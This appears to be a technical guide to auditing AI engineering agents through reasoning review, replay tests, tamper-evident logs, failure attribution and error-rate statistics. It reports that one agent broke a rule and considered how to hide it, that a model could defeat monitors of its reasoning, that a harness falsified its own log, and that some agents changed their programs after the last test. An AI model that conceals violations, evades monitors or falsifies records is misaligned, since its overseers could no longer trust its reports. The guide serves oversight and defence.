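According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning. Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT). *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional.

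An engineering firm that uses such a model usually cannot inspect its training. If a new model version admits fewer guesses in its logs, the firm should see whether its own input checks also find fewer invented values. The firm's harness can create a similar problem without any training. If it rejects every log entry that admits a guess and lets the model rewrite the entry, it may accept a version that keeps the guessed value but no longer says it was a guess. The harness should keep the first version and require a source for the value.

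### What written reasoning can still reveal

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with false ones, because any short account of a model's computation has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% on the hint test therefore does not mean that the other 75% of its explanations were false. An incomplete explanation is still a practical problem for a reviewer, because it may leave out the note that decided the design.

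METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that written reasoning might contain enough information to monitor a model in practice, even if it leaves some things out. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan.

That comparison suggests that reasoning is most informative on tasks the model cannot do without it. METR (2025) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found this pattern. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon could often defeat monitors of its reasoning, but doing so hurt its performance on hard tasks. A long derivation of the loads on a frame is therefore more likely to show how the agent reached its answer than a one-line reason for choosing a familiar connection.

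An engineer can also find information in an agent's reasoning that the agent has kept out of its final report. In *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, an agent had to convert currency with a calculation tool. Its instructions told it not to do arithmetic itself and to stop and report any faulty tool. When a tool returned an unexpected response, the agent broke the rule and hid this from the user. Its reasoning showed that it had recognised the rule and considered how to conceal the violation.

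Explanations also help observers predict a model's answers. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two details. Most tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The models' explanations raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

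However, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, neither of which is the latest model in its line. In one case, GPT-5.2 decided that a car should continue straight ahead, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians, it chose to swerve, though under its stated principle the car should still have gone straight.

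### A replay test for a finished run

A team can test a stated reason by changing an input and running the agent again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of investigation in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a function called with a maximum of 10 and a minimum of 2. It said the function returned values from 2 to 9, but the code returned values from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30, which showed that the names had misled it. In an engineering script, a variable called "total_load" that holds only the imposed load could cause the same problem.

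The researchers also found that a model invented a file name because an instruction forbade any other text. Without that instruction, the model reported that the file was missing. A strict output format can therefore suppress a warning that an engineer needs.

For the beam, the test has five steps:

1. Write down the agent's stated reason and the decision it predicts for the altered input. The prediction should follow the reason even if the engineer disagrees with it.
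2. Copy the finished run and return the copy to a point before the agent used the input.
3. Change one load or material everywhere it appears, including the brief and the list the harness uses for its checks. Otherwise the agent may react to the contradiction.
4. Replay the original and altered versions several times each, with no access to live project files or orders.
5. Compare the decisions with the prediction, and record every replay.

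The original also needs replaying because an agent can choose differently on identical inputs. Even a complete switch from one section to another is not statistically significant with three replays of each version (p = 0.10 by Fisher's exact test), but it is with five (p = 0.008). Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses per version. They counted a change as having an effect if it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no effect if it moved the rate by at most 15. Each investigation ran 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1–2 in model fees. An engineering replay may also need solver time, though the team can stop the replay once the agent has made the decision under test.

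The table shows the test for the IPE 240. The agent's stated reason for choosing this section is that it is the lightest one that meets the deflection limit under the full load.

| Change in the replay | Section the reason predicts | Section that would contradict it | Deflection check on the contradicting section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed load from 7 to 5 kN/m | IPE 220 (23.2 mm) | IPE 240 | accepts (16.5 mm) |
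| Steel from grade S355 to the weaker S235, equally stiff | IPE 240 (20.6 mm) | IPE 270 | accepts (13.9 mm) |
| Old project note from IPE 240 to IPE 270 | IPE 240 (20.6 mm) | IPE 270 | accepts (13.9 mm) |
| Imposed load from 7 to 9 kN/m | IPE 270 (16.7 mm) | IPE 240 | rejects (24.8 mm) |

The team would learn little about the model's reasons by raising the imposed load to 9 kN/m, because the harness would reject the IPE 240 and push the agent towards the IPE 270 whatever had guided its first choice. The other changes are more informative because the check accepts both sections. If the team tests a change where the check forces the answer, it should compare the agent's first proposals, made before any feedback from the check.

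Changing the steel grade also helps show whether the agent sized the beam to limit deflection, as it said, or to provide strength. Deflection depends on stiffness, which is the same for both grades, so an agent limiting deflection should keep the same section. An agent sizing for strength might choose a heavier one. Lowering the load would be a weaker test, because the agent could choose a lighter beam for either reason.

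A replay can also reveal an input that the agent ignored. Suppose the agent left out the permanent load and chose the IPE 220, but its log gives "permanent plus imposed load" as the basis. The team doubles the permanent load from 3 to 6 kN/m and replays the run from before the agent built its model. If the stated reason is true, the agent should now choose an IPE 270, because an IPE 240 would deflect 26.8 mm under 13 kN/m. If it leaves out the permanent load again, it will still choose the IPE 220, and the explanation fails the test. Comparing the solver's input file with the brief would find this error with less work, but a replay can also test inputs that never reach a solver file, such as a note about the connections.

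A successful prediction supports the explanation only for the changes the team tried. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) points out that altering a decision with a change does not prove a unique cause or a stable rule. The agent might respond to load in the tested range and follow an old project note in another. The team should therefore choose changes close to the decisions it expects the agent to make.

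Tools that read a model's internal activity do not yet replace this test. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of them to an AI investigator that had to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. None improved on predictions made from the transcript alone.

### How much weight a stated reason can bear

A reviewer can use an untested explanation in a design file to decide what to check, but should never treat it as evidence that the design is right. A useful test is to read the entry without the explanation. If the requirement, inputs, results and checks still justify the decision, the entry can stand even if the explanation is unfaithful. Otherwise, an engineer has to supply a justification and take responsibility for it. The choice of the IPE 240 passes this test on deflection. A decision to treat a connection as free to rotate "because this is standard practice" fails unless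 the entry also cites the connection drawing or a calculation.

If an agent writes in its reasoning that it guessed a load or skipped a check, the reviewer should investigate before accepting the work. The absence of such an admission is only weak evidence that the agent took no shortcuts, because models often leave out things that influenced them.

Asking the agent to explain an error afterwards reveals little about its real reasons. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short texts to their writers' ages. DeepSeek V4 was right only 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing. After learning the right answers, it referred to its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. The study used only three texts, but it shows that a model can describe a mistake fluently and still be poor at the task. An agent's repetition of a claim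 is also weak evidence for it, as with the assistant that defended wrong physics through three revisions.

A reason that has passed a replay test can help an engineer predict what the agent will do in similar cases, but it does not show that the decision is right. An agent can faithfully report that it used a load of 7 kN/m when the brief requires 10. In the log, the team should label the explanation as the model's own and state which changes they tested, how many replays they ran and which model version they used. For the beam, the label might read: "Model's explanation. Tested with imposed load 5 kN/m and steel S235, five replays each. Language model release of 3 November 2026." After a new model release, the explanation would count as untested again.

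## Auditing a finished run

An auditor usually sees a run only after it has ended, through its files and log. For example, a firm might receive the 6 m beam design with an IPE 220, a report that the 20.3 mm deflection passes the 24 mm limit, and a tidy log. The auditor should make the six checks below in order, because comparing the logged loads with the brief proves little if the log is from another version of the design.

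| Step | What failure looks like | Effort of checking | Cost of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the log is complete and unaltered | The solver's server lists three runs and the log shows two | Minutes with a second record, impossible without one | Every later step relies on a false record |
| Confirm that the submitted version is the tested one | The issued file's fingerprint differs from that of the file that passed | Seconds | The checks apply to another design |
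| Compare the inputs with the request | The brief gives 10 kN/m and the input file 7 | An engineer has to read the brief | A beam that is too small passes its checks |
| Recompute key results by another route | A hand calculation gives 29.0 mm and the report 20.3 | Minutes for a beam, days for a complex structure | A modelling or solver error stays in the design |
| Trace each assumption to its source | The only support for a value is the agent's own text | Grows with the number of assumptions | A guess passes as a fact |
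| Find the earliest wrong decision | The agent's first load list already lacks the permanent load | About half an hour per failed run in one study | The same error returns in the next job |

The auditor should write down the claim under test before opening the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, "An engineer approves the loads" is too vague. An auditable version would be "For every solver run on the project in November, the firm's document system holds an approval of the same load list that predates the run."

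A single run without an approval contradicts the claim that every run was approved, provided the approval records are complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every run and that each run had its approval. In all other cases the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. Losing a day of approvals is a record-keeping fault, but it does not prove that nobody approved the loads.

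### Testing the log

Many tamper-evident logs use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) applies SHA-256, a standard hash function, to the previous hash, the entry's number and its content.

A toy rule shows the effect. It drops the decimal point from the recorded number, adds seven times the previous fingerprint and keeps the last three digits as the new fingerprint.

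| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if the load were 10.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Load in the model, 7.0 kN/m | 070 | 100 |
| Deflection of the IPE 220, 20.3 mm | 693 | 903 |
| Deflection limit, 24.0 mm | 091 | 561 |

Suppose the floor later sags, and someone changes 7.0 to 10.0 in the first entry to hide the missing load. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint gets 100, but the log holds 070. If the editor changes that fingerprint too, the second entry no longer matches it. The editor has to rewrite the whole chain, which then ends in 561 instead of 091. The auditor can detect a complete rewrite only with a copy of the original 091 that the editor could not change, such as one the harness sent to the client when the run ended. Under the toy rule, it is easy to find a different entry with the same fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

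Even with an outside copy of the last fingerprint, a valid chain shows only that the entries have not changed since that copy was made. They may have been false or incomplete from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding harness falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28. Signatures have the same limit. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

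Logs also lose content when no one intends to deceive. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the unmodified SWE-agent harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. This or a similar gap affected 19 of 28 runs in one test by Dai and colleagues. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

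An auditor can find omissions by comparing the log with a second record from outside the harness. Dai and colleagues recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. Software then compared the two records, treating items missing from the harness's log as omissions and items found only in that log as inventions or altered entries. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations in runs of GPT-5.5 and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

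The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so this method's outside record shows only whether that tool exited normally. This gap matters in engineering because the last output of a design run may be the final solver result. The solver should therefore write its output file to a place the harness cannot change.

A firm's solver server may already keep a list of jobs that can serve as a partial second record. A job that is on that list but missing from the agent's log needs an explanation, but it does not prove that the agent hid something. In Zhao's teaching example, a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log shows three. The log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

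### Checking the submitted design against the brief

The version check compares the fingerprint of the issued file with that of the file that passed. It can catch changes made after the last test, as some agents in FEM-Bench made to their programs. The brief needs a fingerprint too, because the client may have revised it after the run. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that stores a fingerprint of the system description it analysed, along with the versions of the tool and the model.

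The auditor lists the inputs from the brief before looking at the agent's list, then compares the two, because a missing item is otherwise easy to overlook. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. All seven errors that every reviewer missed were deletions.

The auditor also needs the working files. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which AI-produced research was audited, with half the cases sound and half faulty. Audits of the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate, hardly better than guessing, but accuracy rose to 81.5% when the audits included the workflow files.

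The recalculation should take its loads from the brief and use a different method. For the beam, the hand calculation is enough. A frame may need a simplified model of its most heavily loaded part, or a second program with inputs entered afresh from the drawings. Because this can take days, the auditor should start with the results that decide whether the design passes.

An auditor tracing assumptions has to check who wrote each source. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to support their findings about a run with quotations and to label where each quotation came from. The models overstated the share of their quotations that rested on something beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points, and 4% to 15% of the quotations did not appear in the material. The auditor should therefore open the cited drawing or page, and treat a value as unsupported if it traces back only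 to something the agent wrote.

### Why exact replay is hard and what to store instead

An auditor who reruns the agent may get a different result even when the original run was genuine. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. A hosted model processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group can change that order. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that this makes output vary even at temperature 0, and that some current models don't accept a temperature setting at all. A tiny difference can change one word, and the rest of the run may then go differently. Results can also differ because providers update their models and tools read databases that change.

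Runs that reach the same result can take different steps. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, three times on each of 50 synthetic data problems. The model reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. It quarantined one record with a negative price in all three runs, but called the tool for alerting a person in only one.

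A harness can avoid this variation by storing every response and reusing it when the same request recurs. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) matches requests to stored responses by fingerprint. For the beam, such a replay can show that the recorded responses lead to the IPE 220, but not what the model would choose today.

The harness has to store the tools' responses as well as the model's. For most tools, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system replayed only the model's responses, and only 2 of 10 tool-using runs finished. The harness should also keep the full files, because a fingerprint can be used to detect that a file has changed but not to restore it.

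Khatchadourian's software filled in a default when it could not read a decision in the model's answer, and the log does not mark which decisions were defaults. The software also rewrote the logs of cases with changing decisions and left their tool outputs empty, so nobody can use those logs to check whether the evidence supported the decisions.

Stored responses are also useful after the audit, for testing fixes. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays some steps from the record and runs the others live with new code. A firm could replay the recorded 7 kN/m input against a new load check and confirm that the check stops it. In the paper's test on six recorded failures with simulated model responses, such replays always failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code.

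### Finding the earliest wrong decision

Before blaming the agent, the auditor should rule out a broken tool or a faulty test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends changing one part of the setup and rerunning the same task to see whether the failure remains. If the evidence fits several causes, the auditor should record the verdict as "unresolved".

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a step whose correction would turn the failure into a success, provided the work after it is sound. If several steps qualify, they choose the earliest. For the beam, the decisive error is the step where the agent left the permanent load out of its load list. The agent later chose an IPE 220, which was right for the load it had.

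Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If a later part of the system is supposed to catch the mistake, they place the failure where that part misses it. In a harness with a load check, the failure would be at the check. The auditor should state which rule the report follows, because this one leads to repairing the harness and the other to repairing the agent.

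Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling it, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method in 2025 found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%.

Scores have since risen. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) gave recent models the benchmark's logs and asked them to identify the faulty step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) added a procedure that links each step to the earlier information it used, marks suspicious steps and follows their effects to the final answer.

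| Method | Test | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Who&When, short runs (9 steps on average) | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | Who&When, short runs | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | Who&When, long runs (29 steps on average) | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | Who&When, long runs | 39.3% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all runs | 52.7% |
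| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 80.3% |

In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, overlooked one film when comparing rankings at step 16, and gave a wrong count at step 19. DeFA compared the table with how the agent used it and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. An auditor can do the same by hand, working back from the wrong result to the last step whose inputs were correct.

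The 80.3% is probably too optimistic for real failures. Who&When Pro takes successful runs, inserts an error and keeps those that then fail (*ReCast*, 2026). Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserted errors can be recognised from their wording. A simple program that scored each step separately found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in two of the benchmark's agent systems. On another benchmark, a similar program found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, by contrast, found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones.

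Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task.

Better records help an automated auditor more than reruns do. In tests by Chen and colleagues, which used models that are now old, one method found the exact step that caused the failure in 17% of cases when given only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when also given their inputs and the system's configuration. Letting it rerun parts of the work raised this to 33%.

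Reruns can still test a suspected step. Shah repeats the run many times from each step and looks for the last step at which a new decision can still correct the result. Suppose the beam design includes the permanent load in 14 of 20 reruns that start from reading the brief, in 14 of 20 that start from writing the load list, and in none that start from choosing the section. The error then lies in the load list, and starting from the brief helps only because the agent has to write the list again. Shah tested the method on artificial processes with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is uncertain. It also fails if the agent leaves out the load every time, because then no rerun corrects the design. In that case the auditor has to correct the list by hand and rerun the later steps.

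The log can help an auditor decide where to begin. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) studied 120 runs of older coding agents. Failed runs more often contained repeated identical actions and series of fixes with no test between them. The study also looked for misread results, such as an agent seeing a failed test and concluding that it had fixed the bug.

### Language models as auditors

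Language models find many errors, but no single model finds them all. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a firm cannot tell how many correct passages a person would also have to check to find those 93 errors.

When several models audit a run, pooling their findings works better than taking a vote. If one model notices a missing load and eight do not, the pooled list includes the load, but the design would pass a majority vote. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

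Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the best of four automated judges reached 0.76 against human labels for types of failure. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), agreement between a person and a language model was 0.72 on failures from the literature and 0.81 on those from GitHub, while agreement between human annotators was at first only about 0.3 to 0.4. The lower figures come from early rounds with unclear categories, so they do not show that a model is a better judge than a person.

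Reviewers agree more easily on the type of failure than on its cause. When the experts working with Chen and colleagues first labelled the faulty step independently, their agreement was 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha). The three models that judged failed FEM-Bench runs gave identical labels in fewer than half the cases. An engineer should therefore treat an automated verdict on the cause as the start of an investigation and confirm it before anyone changes the agent.

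A model can explain a failure well and still miss a falsified log. When given the log, the three models in Dai and colleagues' study named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they did much worse at recognising altered logs.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
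| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Style can influence a model's verdict too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that changes in rhetoric alone can shift the scores AI reviewers give. An automated auditor should therefore receive the brief, the input files and the results before it sees the agent's account of them.

An auditor written in ordinary code gives more consistent verdicts but catches only the faults its rules describe. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a rule-based auditor checked agents that extract data from component datasheets. It agreed with a person on 24 of 27 cases. In the other three it missed a fault, so it caught only three of the six faults in the sample.

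### The engineer who signs

In the United States, an engineer who seals a design takes professional responsibility for it. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics bars engineers from signing plans prepared outside their direction and control. On a strict reading, an engineer who first sees an agent's design when it is finished has not directed or controlled its preparation. An engineer who set the brief, approved the loads and could send the work back has a stronger claim to have done so. Whether either engineer may seal the design depends on the licensing law that applies to the project.

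The engineer must also be able to defend the design. Brian Neff, an engineer at the instrument maker Liquid Instruments, told EEWorld that AI-generated systems should get the same scrutiny as a new engineer, with less oversight as they prove reliable. Neff suggests asking what requirement a test verifies, what assumptions lie behind it and what would happen without it. Liquid Instruments sells an AI design tool, but also warns that faster design creates a backlog if verification stays the same.

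People miss many plausible errors. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, peer reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts, and training helped little. The volunteers who read the altered logs for Dai and colleagues also missed most of the changes. Neither group was checking structural calculations, and a wrong load may be easier to find than a flaw in a paper. Still, a signature after a read-through is weak evidence that a design has no errors.

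Reviewers can improve their chances of catching an error by calculating the expected deflection before they see the agent's figure. A firm can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in some of the designs it sends for review, which it then removes before anyone uses the designs.

### How many decisions to sample

When an agent makes thousands of decisions, a firm may audit a random sample. If a share p of decisions is faulty and the auditor examines n of them, the chance of finding at least one fault is

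1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of decisions are faulty and the auditor examines 100, the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so the audit has an 87% chance of finding at least one fault. To raise that to 95%, the auditor must examine 149 decisions.

The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. If the auditor notices only a third of them, as some peer reviewers did, the effective rate falls from 2% to 0.67%. The chance of finding a fault in 100 decisions is then 49%, and a 95% chance requires a sample of 448. Improving the review can therefore take less effort than enlarging the sample.

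The decisions also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor takes ten decisions from each of ten runs, and in 2% of runs a misread brief makes every decision faulty. The 100 decisions then amount to a sample of ten runs, and the chance of finding a fault is 18%. Taking one decision from each of 100 runs raises the chance back to 87%.

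## Estimating how much error remains

An audit finds errors in finished runs. To decide whether to use an agent on the next hundred jobs, an engineer also needs to estimate how many of the results will be wrong. That estimate has to come from test runs on tasks with known answers.

Agents sometimes report an uncertainty with their results, but it usually doesn't account for the agent's own mistakes. In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (Liu, Abulawi and colleagues, 2025), agents trained neural networks to predict critical heat flux, the point at which the cooling of a nuclear fuel rod deteriorates sharply. The networks give an uncertainty for each prediction, which reflects noise and gaps in the data but not the chance that the agent wrote the wrong script. One of the paper's two agent systems repaired each script only until it ran, and a script that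 runs can still be wrong.

### Pass@k and Pass^k

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a test should repeat each task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the standard estimates are

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

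where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A benchmark averages these estimates over its tasks.

Suppose the agent designs the same beam five times and gets it right three times. There are ten ways to choose three of the five attempts. Only one of them contains three successes, so Pass^3 is 10%. Because only two attempts failed, every choice includes at least one success, so Pass@3 is 100%.

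| Measure | Estimate | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (one attempt) | 60% | The agent runs once per job and someone reviews the result |
| Pass@3 | 100% | The agent produces several candidates and a reliable check picks a right one |
| Pass^3 | 10% | The agent does the same kind of job repeatedly and every result has to be right |

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced Pass^k for work such as customer service, and associates Pass@k with programming, where tests can identify a working solution. Engineering often lacks such a test. If the beam agent includes the permanent load in only one of three attempts, the deflection check still accepts all three, so a Pass@3 of 100% is little help in identifying the correct one.

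The two measures can differ widely. On 48 multi-stage analysis tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash had a Pass@3 of 54% and a Pass^3 of 31%, so it succeeded at 11 tasks on some but not all of its three attempts. The three-out-of-three results for FEM-Bench and StructureClaw in earlier sections are also Pass^3.

Accuracy alone does not determine either measure. GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks in τ-bench. If every task had been equally hard, its Pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. The measured value was about 25%, because the agent handled some tasks reliably and usually failed at others.

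Replacing the formulas with powers of the measured accuracy gives biased estimates. In the beam example, 1 − 0.4³ gives 94% for Pass@3 and 0.6³ gives 22% for Pass^3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that this shortcut underestimates Pass@k. The shortcut also overestimates Pass^k on average. However, the standard Pass^k estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, so *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses the shortcut for Pass^k, with 20 trials per task. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate of Pass@k exists with fewer than k trials.

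Each attempt must also start afresh. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the estimates assume earlier attempts do not affect later ones. If the agent can read the files from its first attempt, its second is not a separate trial. Several checks on one design do not count as several attempts either, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) calls treating test cases as trials a category error.

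### More tasks or more repeats

A team with a budget of 200 test runs can try 200 tasks once each or 20 tasks ten times each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of the average pass rate for M tasks with N runs each:

variance = (τ² + w/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and w is the average variance of single outcomes within a task. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 50% on the other half, τ² is 0.04 and w is 0.17.

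| Test | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 10 runs each | 5.3 points |
| 20 tasks, unlimited runs | 4.5 points |
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 3.2 points |

A team that wants to know the average error rate should use as many different tasks as it can, because new tasks reduce both sources of error and repeats reduce only one. It should also repeat a subset of the tasks to estimate Pass^k. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the real work. If the team tests only simple beams, more runs won't correct the bias.

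### How errors compound over a long task

If a design takes 20 independent decisions and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. For the whole design to be right 95% of the time, each decision would have to be right 99.74% of the time.

Engineering decisions are rarely independent, since one misread brief can make ten of them wrong. When errors cluster like this, more designs are completely right than if errors were independent at the same rate, but the wrong designs contain more errors. However the errors are related, the chance that a design has at least one is at least the largest single error rate and at most the sum of all the rates. For 20 decisions that are each wrong 1% of the time, that chance is between 1% and 20%, so between 80% and 99% of designs are completely right.

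Multiplying success rates gives the exact overall success rate even for dependent steps, if each rate counts only the runs in which every earlier step succeeded. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* measured such rates for a five-stage simulation of lithium diffusion in a battery electrolyte, with 300 runs of each main set-up. The basic agents passed all five stages in 29.7% of runs, an average of 78% per stage. Adding records of past successes, a self-describing file format and reviewer models raised the overall rate to 74.7%, or 94% per stage. In 100 runs with more reasoning effort, the overall rate reached 90.0%, or 98% per stage. Even at that rate, a workflow of 20 similar stages would succeed only 66% of the time.

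Those tests replaced the computationally intensive simulations with stored results. Four of 30 runs of the whole workflow ended in silent errors, compared with 12 of 30 for a single agent. The workflow's silent error rate was therefore 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 31%. This estimate applies to only one workflow.

Checks between steps can stop errors from accumulating. Suppose a check after each of the 20 decisions catches 80% of the errors and the agent corrects them. Each decision is then wrong 0.2% of the time, and the whole design is right 96% of the time. A single check at the end that catches 80% of wrong designs misses errors in 3.6% of runs, about the same share, but it also rejects another 14.6% of runs after the agent has done all the work.

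A decision that no check covers contributes more to the remaining error than a checked one. If the checks never catch a wrong load list, the load list keeps its 1% error rate, which is as much as five checked decisions combined.

### What a test without failures can support

The formula for sampling decisions in an audit also works for test runs. If the agent's error rate is p, the chance that n independent runs contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance falls below 5% at n = 299. A team therefore needs 299 independent, error-free runs to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

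The 95% confidence level means that if the agent's true error rate were 1% or more, the chance of all 299 runs succeeding would be less than 5%. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the agent's error rate is below 1%. That probability also depends on what the team knew before the test.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
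| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Before testing starts, the team has to choose the number of runs and the number of failures it will tolerate. If it extends the test whenever a failure occurs, the stated confidence no longer holds. Testing alone soon becomes impractical for rare but serious errors, since supporting a claim of less than one error in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

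The runs must also be independent, and 300 runs on only ten beams are not. A rough correction is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same task. With 30 runs on each of ten beams and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent runs. Even if none fails, they show only that the error rate is likely to be below about 15%. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, found correlations between 0.25 and 0.81 in six of seven collections of agent runs. In one of these collections, 520 runs on 13 tasks were equivalent to about 30 independent runs.

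A claim of this kind applies only to the agent and the mix of tasks that the team tested. Suppose the agent is wrong on 0.5% of simple beams and 10% of frames, and the team tests it only on beams. If one job in five later involves a frame, the same agent's overall error rate becomes 2.4%. A new model version, prompt or tool can also change the error rate on the original tasks, and the team can't tell from the old runs by how much. If the team fixes the prompt after a failed run, it therefore has to start counting runs again from zero.

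The statement of risk should therefore name what the team tested. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the task, trial, versions, budget, model, prompts, tools, memory, checks, recovery rules and points where people intervene. For the beam agent, the statement might read: "The language model release of 3 November 2026, with beam tool 1.4 and rule set 12, designed 299 different simply supported beams drawn at random from our projects. Engineers compared each design with its brief and found no wrong section. With 95% confidence, the error rate on such beams is below 1%."

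### Deciding when to accept a result or ask an engineer

An error rate describes the agent's work as a whole, but a harness has to decide about each result. Conformal methods use past cases with known outcomes to set a threshold for that decision.

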